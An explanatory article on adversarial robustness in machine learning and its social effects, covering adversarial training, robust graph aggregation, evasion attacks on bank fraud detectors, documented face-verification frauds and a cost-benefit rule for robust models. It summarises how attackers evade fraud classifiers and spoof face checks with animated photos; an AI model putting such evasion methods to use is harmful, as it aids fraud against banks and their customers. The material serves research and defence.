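# The social effects of robust machine learning: fraud, safety, automation bias and surveillance

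## What is a robust model, and what is it said to do to society?

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when something alters its inputs, such as a person trying to cause a mistake or fog in front of a camera. Models now filter spam and malware, match faces and help steer cars. In each of these uses, someone has a motive to fool the model or could be hurt when it fails. Researchers who build robust models expect them to reduce fraud and make machines safer, but they also worry that people will stop checking the machines and that surveillance will become harder to escape. How likely these effects are depends on which changes to its inputs a model can resist.

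### Fooling a classifier

Most work on robustness concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as spam or ordinary mail, fraud or genuine payment, one person's face or another's. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for the field, distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match a collection of labelled examples as closely as possible. At deployment, the parameters usually stay fixed and the model labels new inputs.

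An attacker can interfere during training or use. Poisoning means altering the training data so that the model errs in a way the attacker has chosen. Evasion means altering an input at the time of use, without changing the model. A spammer can poison a filter by slipping junk into the "good" mail from which it learns, or evade it by rewording a message until it gets through. An input altered to make a model err is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed-limit signs, and people in glasses whom recognition systems misidentified in high-security settings.

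Calling a model robust makes little sense without saying what it is robust against, so researchers write down a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has the training data, the design and the parameters, to "black-box", where the attacker can perhaps send queries and read the answers, but little more. White-box attackers are rare in real life, but researchers like to test against them because a defence that survives one will probably survive a weaker attacker too.

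Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguished adversarial robustness, which is robustness to inputs that someone altered on purpose to cause an error, from corruption robustness, which is robustness to unintended disturbances such as fog. Most of the field now uses this distinction. Their benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, motion blur and sensor noise, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Each corruption is applied at five levels of severity.

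Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness differ in how they are calculated as much as in motive. Corruption robustness is how often the model is right, on average, across the disturbances it is likely to meet. Adversarial robustness is whether the model is still right under the most damaging alteration within some limit. If a classifier correctly handles 999 of 1,000 possible alterations of a photograph, its average score for that photograph is 99.9 per cent, but it scores zero against an attacker who can find the remaining alteration.

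Progress on one kind of robustness sometimes carries over to the other, but not reliably. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial examples made a model noticeably steadier under everyday disturbances, even though attackers had already bypassed that defence. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) measured both kinds and concluded that a gain against adversarial alterations does not imply one against common corruptions.

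### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the model's average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an imaginary attacker alter every input first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards. $x$ is an input, say a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. $\delta$ is the alteration, which for a photograph is a list of small changes, one for each colour value of each pixel, and $x+\delta$ is the altered photograph. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations the attacker may use; Mądry and colleagues allowed any that changed no value by more than a fixed amount. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer of a model with parameters $\theta$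 gets further from $y$. The "max" selects the permitted alteration that makes the loss largest. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs of inputs and labels drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of data the model will face. The "min" selects the parameters for which this average of worst cases is smallest.

Adversarial training therefore nests an attack inside a training problem, and in practice the trainers alternate between the two. For each training image, they run an attack that changes the pixels step by step to raise the loss, and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside $\mathcal{S}$. Then they adjust the parameters so that the model gives the altered image its original label. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a model that classified more than 89 per cent of handwritten digits correctly under their strongest attacks. On small colour photographs, which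 are harder to classify, the figure was 46 per cent.

If the worst-case loss is tiny for every input, no permitted alteration can fool the model. But the attack used in training may miss the most damaging alteration, so a model that survives every known attack may be less robust than it looks. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on a model's robustness. A robustness certificate gives a lower bound by proving, sometimes only with high probability, that no alteration within a stated limit changes the output.

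### One bad value: the mean and the medoid

Besides training a model on attacks, developers can make it robust by changing its internal calculation so that a few bad values cannot do much harm. An old idea from statistics shows how. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3. Their medoid, the member of the set with the smallest total distance to all the others, is also 3. An attacker then replaces the largest numbers, one after another, with 1,000.

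| Values replaced | Mean | Medoid | Soft Medoid (temperature 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| one | 202 | 3 | 2.98 |
| two | 401.2 | 3 | 2.71 |
| three | 600.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An attacker who controls one value can move the mean anywhere. The medoid of five values does not move until the attacker controls three of them, and then the attacker can move it anywhere too. The breakdown point is the share of values an attacker must control to do this. For large sets, it is practically zero for the mean and one half for the medoid, which is the highest possible for an estimator of this kind.

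The last column of the table covers *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020). Graph neural networks are models that learn from things and the links between them, such as accounts joined by payments or papers joined by citations. To classify an account, such a network combines numerical descriptions of the account's neighbours, commonly with a sum or a weighted mean. Anyone who can create a false link can add a value to that mean. In an example that Geisler and colleagues plotted, false links had to supply only about a quarter of the values to push the result outside the region occupied by the genuine neighbours.

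The medoid would resist this, but it jumps from one member of the set to another, which is a problem for neural networks because they learn by small, smooth adjustments. The Soft Medoid is a compromise, a weighted average in which a value's weight shrinks exponentially as its total distance from the other values grows. A setting called the temperature controls how sharply the weight shrinks. Near zero the result is the medoid, and at very high temperatures it is the plain mean. As long as genuine values are in the majority, an attacker who pushes a false value further out reduces its influence, because its weight falls much faster than its size grows. Geisler and colleagues proved that the breakdown point stays at one half for any fixed temperature.

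They then replaced the mean with the Soft Medoid at every step where the network combines neighbours. An item with only two or three links is still vulnerable, because a few false links can make up half of its neighbourhood. They therefore combined the method with another that spreads each item's connections more widely. On Cora ML, a standard network of citations between papers, their most robust version roughly tripled the score for how many correct answers they could certify, but its accuracy on unaltered data was 77.0 per cent, compared with 82.3 for a plain network. A milder setting more than doubled the score without reducing accuracy.

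A robust model resists the kinds of alteration its designers had in mind. The method made the networks more resistant to false links, but less robust when the attacker altered the descriptions of the items and left the links alone. Geisler and colleagues also offered a variant that did better against this second kind of attack.

In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), the group introduced a successor, the Soft Median, and attacked it directly. It outperformed undefended networks by a wide margin against all but the smallest attacks. Earlier tests of defences had mostly reused attacks designed for an undefended network, but *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular defences with attacks tailored to each. The team included two of the Soft Medoid's inventors. Under these attacks, measured robustness dropped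 by 40 per cent on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than no defence. The Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than its inventors had reported.

### Four claims from 2020

The paper on the Soft Medoid appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which in 2020 required authors to add a broader impact statement on the ethical aspects and social consequences of their work. Authors had to "discuss both positive and negative outcomes", according to the rule as quoted in *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 91 of that year's papers. The statement by Geisler and colleagues is one paragraph, and three of its sentences contain four claims about robust models.

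The claim is that robust models "certainly come with less opportunity of (fraudulent) manipulation" and "will enable" artificial intelligence in new settings such as safety-critical systems, "with all the related pros and cons". As for harms, robust graph networks "might cause" more automation bias, which is people's tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, either by accepting its wrong advice or by missing what it missed. Such networks might also leave "fewer loopholes e.g. in the surveillance implemented in authoritarian systems".

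The wording becomes less confident, from "certainly" to "will" to "might", but the evidence does not follow the same order. The two benefits have no citation, while the harms have one each: a 1998 study of high-tech cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues for automation bias, and a 2018 report by Akin Ünver on artificial intelligence and authoritarianism for surveillance. Geisler and colleagues ran no experiment on any of the four effects, which are forecasts made in passing by people whose expertise is in the method.

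Schneider, Rusak and colleagues made similar forecasts in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). They worked on corruption robustness, which involves no attacker. Their technique recalibrates a vision model on the blurred or snowy images it is currently receiving. They hoped for gains in reliability and safety in uses such as self-driving cars and health care. They also warned of automation bias, which they described as "an undue trust in vision models", because a model that copes with common corruptions might still fail quickly on something slightly different, such as reflections from a surface. They listed surveillance as a likely use that concerned them.

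In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) copied features of the primate eye, such as vision that is sharp at the centre and coarse at the edges, to make image classifiers harder to fool with small alterations. In their statement, they predicted vehicles that malicious people cannot mislead and more trustworthy medical imaging, but also surveillance that is "much more difficult to avoid" and authoritarian governments with tighter control of their citizens. They also cautioned that every defence against adversarial attacks proposed so far had eventually turned out to be vulnerable, which applies to all of these predictions.

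Three teams using different methods arrived at overlapping lists of worries, which is some sign that the worries are natural. The overlap is weak evidence that they are right, since all three teams were answering the same prompt from the same research community.

### Why the claims belong together

Engineers are unlikely to be able to build a kind of robustness that brings the benefits without the harms, because the training objective doesn't distinguish between alterations by who makes them or why. It has symbols for the input, the label, the alteration and the set of permitted alterations, but none for the person making the alteration or their reasons.

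Spectacle frames printed with a pattern that confuses face recognition might help a thief get into someone else's account, or help a demonstrator get home without the police learning who was in the square. If the pattern falls within $\mathcal{S}$, training works equally against both. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* with the example of a mask, which affects a recognition system in the same way whether a protester or a bank robber wears it. They also asked "safe from whom?" in response to a 2019 call by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, for machine learning that is safe and that nobody can deceive.

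The "correct" label $y$ in the objective is whatever the model's operator has decided to count as correct. A bank may attach the word "fraud" to a payment, and an interior ministry may attach a name to a face in a crowd. Robust training makes the operator's preferred answer harder for anyone else to change, and whether that is welcome depends on who the operator is. Designers can leave a kind of alteration out of $\mathcal{S}$, but this helps everyone who uses it, whether thief or dissident. In a 2020 impact statement quoted by Albert, Delano and colleagues, Yang and colleagues conceded that no technique for improving robustness exists "that can be applied only to positive-impact applications".

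Fraud and surveillance are directly linked because in both, a person alters an input and a robust model resists the alteration. Safety and automation bias are linked through the people who work with the model. A model that fails less often is better suited to a car or a hospital, but it also gives the driver or doctor fewer errors to catch, and so less reason to keep checking. Corruption robustness alone could produce this effect without any attacker, which is why Schneider and colleagues could raise the concern about undue trust in a paper on corruptions such as blur and snow.

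A model can have one kind of robustness without the other, so a single product may not have all four effects. For example, a camera system may work well in fog but still fail when shown a printed pattern. Such a system could make driving safer and drivers less watchful without making it harder to commit fraud or for dissidents to evade surveillance.

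## How do fraudsters fool models, and does robust training stop them?

A fraudster can make a payment, choose its size and timing, and see whether it goes through. They can't access the bank's fraud model or change most of the numbers the bank feeds into it.

### From payment to score

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical online bank checks a transfer. The bank receives a short record of the customer's identity, the amount, the time, the recipient's account and the connection's IP address. Its software combines this record with the customer's earlier ones to calculate aggregated features, such as the number of payments in the past day, the average amount over the past month, and whether the recipient is new. A classifier then uses these features to score how suspicious the transfer is. Carminati and colleagues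 assumed that a bank has enough staff to inspect about 1 per cent of transactions, so only those with the highest scores reach a person.

Real systems can use hundreds of features. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, worked with about 250 that experts had designed for a payment network. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. In one example, a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of 100. If the fraudster halves that payment, the hourly total, which is an aggregated feature, falls by only about 4 per cent, to 1,150.

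*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the features of a card payment by whether a thief can see or change them. The thief can set some features, such as the amount. The thief knows others but can't change them, such as the card number. The thief usually can't even see the rest, such as the earlier payments on the card.

### How payments differ from photographs

Most research on adversarial examples has used images, where almost any combination of pixel values is still a picture. But a payment record has to obey rules. For example, its amount can't be negative, and its card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. The bank can reject a record that breaks these rules before it reaches the model. Aggregated features make attacks harder still, because a change to them that would fool the model may not correspond to any payment a person could make.

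Testing the model is also expensive for fraudsters. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), co-written by an employee of the payments company Worldline, points out that every trial needs a stolen or cloned card, which costs money and may be blocked by the bank. Investigators may still block the card after a payment goes through, so the thief doesn't know at once whether the trick worked. The bank also keeps retraining its model as spending habits change. Poisoning the training data looks harder still, because a few fraudsters can't easily add enough payments to affect a model trained on the huge number a bank processes each day. The paper notes that retraining might make poisoning easier if the newest payments influence the model disproportionately.

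Fraudsters have an easier task in one respect than people who alter photographs to fool a model. An altered photograph usually has to look normal to a person, but nobody looks at most payments, so a fraudster only has to get past the automatic check.

The models differ too. Banks often use collections of decision trees, which sort payments through a series of yes-or-no questions. Many attacks on neural networks follow the slope of the loss to find the most damaging small change to the input. A tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so there is no slope to follow and the attacker has to search by trial and error.

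Fraud is also rare. In one widely used dataset of European card payments, 0.17 per cent are fraudulent. A model that approved every payment would be right 99.83 per cent of the time and catch no fraud, so accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud model.

### Attacks on simulated banks

Carminati and colleagues used records from one banking group to test attacks. The records covered about 549,000 transfers from 2012 and 2013 and 471,000 from 2014 and 2015. They contained no known fraud, so the team worked with banking experts to add synthetic thefts modelled on typical ones. They assumed an attacker who could see a month of the victim's payments, pay on the victim's behalf and use an old set of bank records. The attacker used these records to train a stand-in for the bank's model, and carried out only the thefts that the stand-in classed as legitimate.

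The table compares how many ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed with how many it missed under this attack. The ranges cover three strategies, from many smaller thefts to a few large ones.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasive frauds missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (decision trees that vote) | 3.8% | 60–63% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 6.4% | 80–87% |
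| Active learning (a mixed system that analysts correct) | 10.3% | 54–84% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer (the bank's own system) | 88.5% | 75–95% |

The attack explains little of Banksealer's result in the last row, which looks the most alarming because the system was in actual use. Banksealer also missed most of the ordinary frauds. The team had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly flagged foreign transactions. The random forest shows the attack's effect more clearly, because it caught nearly all the ordinary frauds and the attack raised its misses about sixteenfold.

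An attacker with complete knowledge of the detector evaded all six detectors every time, while partial knowledge gave little advantage over none. Carminati and colleagues still thought the attack would be hard to carry out, because banks guard their records closely. It would also be risky, because the random forest detected 68 to 93 per cent of attacks when the attacker had no knowledge of the detector, counting all thefts from one victim as a single attack.

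Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA, an attack that does not need old bank records or the victim's history. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a reward, here an accepted payment. Every trial counts as an attempted fraud, so the success rates include the program's failures while it is learning.

On synthetic payments, with all the aggregated features hidden from the thief, the attack succeeded against a neural network in 80 per cent of the first 300 attempts and 97 per cent of 4,000. Against a random forest, it succeeded in 24 and 28 per cent. The thief gains little against the random forest, which missed 18 per cent of ordinary frauds anyway. Over 4,000 attempts, the thief would also have almost 2,900 payments refused and could lose a card each time.

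The random forest did worse on real card payments from 2013. When the thief could not control three-quarters of the features, the attack succeeded against it in 64 to 69 per cent of 4,000 attempts, compared with 96 per cent against the neural network. But the features in this dataset are anonymous, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones the thief controlled. They also balanced the numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, so the task differs from a bank's, where almost every payment is genuine.

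### Gangs and their linked accounts

The graph neural networks described earlier classify an account partly by its neighbours, so an organised group can try to fool them by manipulating those neighbours. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add new accounts or records and link them to their fraudulent ones to help these blend in. Their program, MonTi, chooses the descriptions and links of all the additions at once, whereas most earlier attacks added them one by one.

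The attack was tested on fake news, spam reviews and medical insurance claims, against three fraud detectors. The attacker developed it on a simpler stand-in model. On fake news, the share of fraudulent items that passed as genuine rose from 48 to 88 per cent for one detector, from 56 to 89 for another, and from 22 to 41 for GAGA, the most resistant. The effect was much smaller on insurance claims, which are the closest of the three to financial fraud. Each detector missed about 16 per cent of fraudulent claims before the attack and between 19 and 27 per cent after it.

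Larger gangs were better at evading detection. In the news data, the first detector's miss rate rose from 48 to 59 per cent when the gang's items and their immediate neighbours numbered ten or fewer, and from 55 to 99 per cent when they numbered more than 1,000.

Choi and colleagues gave these attackers a large advantage by letting them see the whole network and some of its labels. A gang defrauding an insurer would not normally see the whole network of claims. Choi and colleagues suggested defences, including adversarial training and methods that examine groups instead of single accounts, but did not test them. Robust averaging, such as the Soft Medoid, should help as long as false neighbours are a minority, but a large gang could try to make them the majority.

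### What training on attacks saved, and what it cost

Melo and colleagues tested adversarial training on a model and data close to those of a working payment system. They kept every card with a fraud but only a twentieth of the other cards, which left about 34 million online payments, 1.2 per cent of them fraudulent. Their decision-tree classifier caught 58 per cent of the frauds when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of legitimate payments.

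The researchers altered only what a fraudster could alter, and recalculated or estimated the effect on the aggregated features. After interviewing experts, they assigned each alteration a cost, on a scale where making every alteration at once has a cost of 100. A false location has a cost of 4 because it is easy to fake, changing the amount has a cost of up to 26, and switching to a different stolen card has a cost of 49. During training, the program searched for alterations that would make frauds look innocent while keeping the total cost within a budget.

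Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a performance drop of about 30 per cent. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models still performed well. Adversarial training also reduced performance by 4 to 7 per cent when nobody attacked, and the loss was largest for the models trained on the most aggressive attacks.

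A bank therefore has to guess how hard fraudsters will try. The model trained on cheap alterations resisted them better than models trained on expensive ones did, but it had not been trained to resist a change of card. Lunghi and colleagues had warned in 2023 that underestimating the threat leaves a bank exposed, while overestimating it causes extra missed frauds or false alarms every day.

The experiment used real payments, but the researchers created the attacks, and they used the same kind of search to train the model and to test it. Melo and colleagues wanted a further trial on data that fraudsters were known to have manipulated.

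Robust training may not affect performance on unaltered data the same way everywhere. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a small neural network that predicts loan defaults and found that slight alterations to the data reduced its ability to rank borrowers by about 10.6 per cent. Adversarial training recovered much of that loss and also improved the ranking on unaltered data. This is one researcher's result with one small network, so it deserves much less weight than the Feedzai experiment.

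### FraudBench and the rules of the test

How robust a fraud model looks depends heavily on whether the simulated attacker has to follow the data's rules. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this effect on four public datasets: the European card payments mentioned above, online payments (IEEE-CIS), simulated card payments (Sparkov), and Lending Club loans. The loan task is to predict default rather than fraud, but loan records have unusually clear rules about which numbers fit together.

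The main attack has full access to a neural network and takes ten small steps towards a wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues ran it under three protocols:

- Protocol A lets the attack alter anything, even if the result is an impossible record.
- Protocol B runs the same attack and then throws away the impossible records.
- Protocol C builds the rules into the attack. One version, C1, repairs the record after every step. The other, C2, also locks the fields that an attacker couldn't change.

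Zeng and colleagues measured how well the neural network ranked bad cases above good ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad cases in the data. Under Protocol A, the attack reduced the score by 12.5 per cent on the European payments, 65.9 on the loans, 82.6 on IEEE-CIS and 99.1 on Sparkov. But almost none of the altered records outside the European set were possible. The European set served as a control because its columns are anonymous, which leaves no rules for an altered record to break.

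The next table shows how many alterations changed the model's prediction and still left a valid record. The counts are averages over three runs, so some are not whole numbers.

| Dataset | B: filtered afterwards | C1: repaired at each step | C2: repaired, with fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

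The jump on the loan data comes mostly from one formula. A loan of amount $P$, at a monthly interest rate $r$ over $t$ months, has a fixed monthly instalment:

$$\text{instalment}=\frac{P\,r\,(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

For a loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months, the formula gives an instalment of 332.14. If the borrower asks for 10,500, the instalment rises to 348.75. An attack that ignores the formula changes the amount, the rate and the instalment separately, so the three almost never agree afterwards. Protocol B discards nearly all of these records, which makes the model look safe. Under Protocol C, the program changes the amount or the rate and then overwrites the instalment with the correct value. Following the formula weakens the attack very little, and it still fools the model.

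Locking fields raised the number of changed predictions on valid records from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, even though it gives the attacker less to work with. The attack changed roughly 2,830 predictions either way, but about a quarter of those records broke some other rule without the locks, and all of them were valid with the locks. So on the loan data, the model relied on things that borrowers can influence, such as the amount, the term and the income they report.

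Locking had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, where valid successes fell from 93.7 to 4.3. Most of the useful information in this dataset was in fields that only the institution controls. A bank may therefore gain a good deal of protection from its choice of features, before it does any robust training.

The protocol can change which model looks most robust. In a separate attack that only queries the model, the neural network was the most robust of three models on IEEE-CIS under Protocol A, but XGBoost was under Protocol B.

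Zeng and colleagues then compared defences, using C2 for the three datasets with rules and A for the European payments. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
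| European card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training was the best defence on the datasets with rules. On the loans, it restored the score to its level without an attack. Its gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were smaller, but still larger than the standard deviation between runs. Clipping, which pulls extreme values back towards the normal range, never helped and made results clearly worse on two datasets. The ensemble, which averages the predictions of three different models, had the best score on the European payments but did very badly on the other datasets, so combining models is not a dependable defence.

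The benchmark has weaknesses. The loan model was poor, since a random ranking would have scored about 0.20. The count of 2,832.3 includes any changed prediction, so it may include sound loans that the attack made look risky, which no fraudster would want. The limit on alterations is statistical and, unlike the Feedzai costs, doesn't reflect what each alteration would cost a criminal. The main attack doesn't work on decision trees, so the tests of adversarial training and clipping apply only to neural networks. Banks often use decision trees, and the Feedzai experiment is better evidence for those models because it tested them.

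### Crimes in which a model was fooled

Criminals have fooled models outside the laboratory, and the documented examples here all involve identity checks. In the best-known case, brought by prosecutors in Shanghai, two fraudsters surnamed Wu and Zhou began getting past a government-run face-verification system in China in 2018. According to ID Tech Wire, they bought facial images on the black market and set up a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* describes how they animated the photographs to look live, making the faces nod, blink and open their mouths.

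Accounts differ on how much money was involved. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* valued the fake invoices at US$76.2 million, or about 500 million yuan. Biometric Update wrote that the pair netted that sum, and MITRE (2023), an American non-profit that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, described losses of over $77 million. The South China Morning Post's reading is the safest, because the face value of a fake invoice is not what the forger earns or what the state loses. The press coverage goes back to a single report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, which The Star (2021) also credited, so the number of outlets adds little confirmation.

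In a more recent and much smaller case, a man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get past a financial platform's face check, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). He got into 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan (about US$2,200), and a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reported that another Chinese group used similar fake videos to unblock accounts and pass real-name checks.

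Other cases that look similar don't involve a fooled model. On a Hong Kong building site, a foreman had the stored photographs of six workers replaced with a picture of one accomplice, who then scanned his own face to record their attendance. The face recognition worked correctly, because it matched the accomplice to his own picture. *Eight months’ jail for beating facial recognition system*, from the city's anti-corruption agency, ICAC, put the false wages at over HK$250,000. Not every case in MITRE's catalogue is a crime, either. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that one attack on identity checks by phone, which replaces the camera's video with false video, came from the internal test team of iProov, a company that sells such checks.

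This list is short compared with the thousands of successful evasions in a single benchmark, and none of the crimes on it involved a model that scores payments. The list is probably incomplete, because banks rarely publish their failures and a fraud that a model never flags may leave no sign that anyone tried to fool it. Still, there is some evidence that ordinary card thieves don't bother with sophisticated evasion. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues cited earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore a cardholder's habits before first using a stolen card.

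Adversarial training against small changes to an image would probably not have stopped the face-check frauds either. Wu and Zhou's videos showed the faces of the people they were impersonating, so even a perfectly robust face matcher would have accepted the videos. The system needed a separate check for whether a living person was in front of the camera, trained on fake videos as well as real ones.

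## How much fraud would robust models prevent, and at what price?

In the Feedzai experiment, adversarial training protected a fraud model under attack but made it somewhat worse when nobody attacked. Whether a bank should accept that trade-off depends on how often fraudsters try to fool its model and how much it loses when they succeed. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) expressed this trade-off as a formula and concluded that most companies should not build robust models, at least for now.

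### The break-even rule

Suppose an ordinary model is right in a share $A$ of cases, and attacks make up a share $p$ of everything it judges. A robust version is right slightly less often, in a share $A-z$. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$, and a mistake that an attacker causes costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assumed that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally expensive when

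$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the cost of the ordinary model, which makes its usual mistakes on harmless inputs and loses to every attack. On the right, the robust model's higher error rate applies to harmless inputs and attacks alike. Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z^{*}=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

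If both kinds of mistake cost the same, this simplifies to $z^{*}=pA$. A model that is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks in 1 per cent of cases can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust version has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate.

Equal costs are unrealistic for fraud, as Raff and colleagues acknowledged. When a bank wrongly approves an ordinary borrower, it may recover some of the money through the courts, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs 20 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the tolerable loss of accuracy in the same example rises from 0.95 to about 16 points. The table applies the formula to other values, still for a model that is 95 per cent accurate.

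| Attacks as a share of inputs | Equal costs | Attack costs 20 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 1.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 16.0 points | 47.7 points |

The last figure would justify using a model that got more than half of its decisions wrong, so the formula is unreliable at extreme values. It is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on two numbers that few companies know.

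Robust training also costs more. Raff and colleagues estimated that it can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. The extra cost matters less when it is spread over more decisions. In the equal-cost example, a robust model that gives up half a point of accuracy avoids 45 mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. If robust training costs an extra $1 million, a payment network that makes 100 million decisions with the model recovers the money if each mistake costs more than about $2.20. For a firm that makes 100,000 decisions, each mistake must cost more than about $2,200.

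Both assumptions about attacks make the robust model look more valuable than it is. Raff and colleagues cited tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time. If a third of attacks on the ordinary model succeed, the tolerable loss in the equal-cost example drops from 0.95 points to about 0.28. But the formula treats the rate of attack as fixed, which could make robustness look less valuable than it is. Fraudsters who succeed are likely to come back, and those who fail may try another bank.

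### Why accuracy is the wrong measure for fraud

Robust models tend to be less accurate because they rely less on useful patterns that an attacker could easily fake. If stolen cards are mostly used at night, for example, the time of a payment helps an ordinary model detect fraud until thieves switch to daytime purchases. A robust model gives the time less weight, so it misses some of the thieves who still use stolen cards at night.

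This loss barely changes accuracy, because fraud is so rare. If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, an ordinary model that catches 600 of the frauds and wrongly flags 10,000 genuine payments is 98.960 per cent accurate. A robust model that wrongly flags the same number but catches only 560 frauds is 98.956 per cent accurate, so letting through 40 more frauds lowers accuracy by 0.004 percentage points. Another robust model might catch 600 frauds but wrongly flag 20,000 genuine payments, which would lower accuracy by a full percentage point. Under the break-even rule, the second robust model would count as 250 times worse than the first, although a bank might well prefer it.

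A bank would do better to count the frauds it catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. The Feedzai results allow a rough calculation of this kind. Adversarial training saved about 30 per cent of performance under moderate attacks but reduced it by 4 to 7 per cent without them, so it would be worth using once fraudsters disguised somewhere between 12 and 19 per cent of frauds. This assumes that real disguises work about as well as the simulated ones and that all frauds cost the same. The true share is unknown, but it may well be lower for ordinary card theft, given the earlier evidence that most thieves don't imitate the cardholder.

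### Defences outside the model

Companies can also make attacks rarer, which lowers $p$ and therefore the value of a robust model. Raff and colleagues reviewed the main types of attack and judged that, for an average company, only evasion by someone with little or partial knowledge of the model was both realistic and hard to prevent by other means. They considered poisoning unrealistic for most attackers. A company can still guard against it by attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which reveals any later change to either.

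Against evasion, they recommended requiring some proof from people, such as a registered payment card, before the model judges them. The company can also add hand-written rules, or retrain the model every few months so that a trick stops working before it becomes profitable. They also advised every company to check a random sample of decisions carefully to estimate an upper limit on the rate of attack. For example, if investigators check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, the true rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, provided they would recognise an attack.

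Raff and colleagues thought the remedy for the Chinese tax-invoice fraud was to depend less on face recognition. The tax office could have used fingerprints, or registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. These measures create extra work for honest users, but they would have made the fake videos useless.

Raff and colleagues' argument gives a typical firm good reason to wait before adopting robust models, but it doesn't apply to banks. They advised banks, governments and companies that supply models to others to treat robustness as a primary concern, because attackers have so much to gain. They also expected the case for robustness to grow stronger over time, since fooling the model becomes the easiest way in once a company has closed the others.

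### Which losses a robust model could reach

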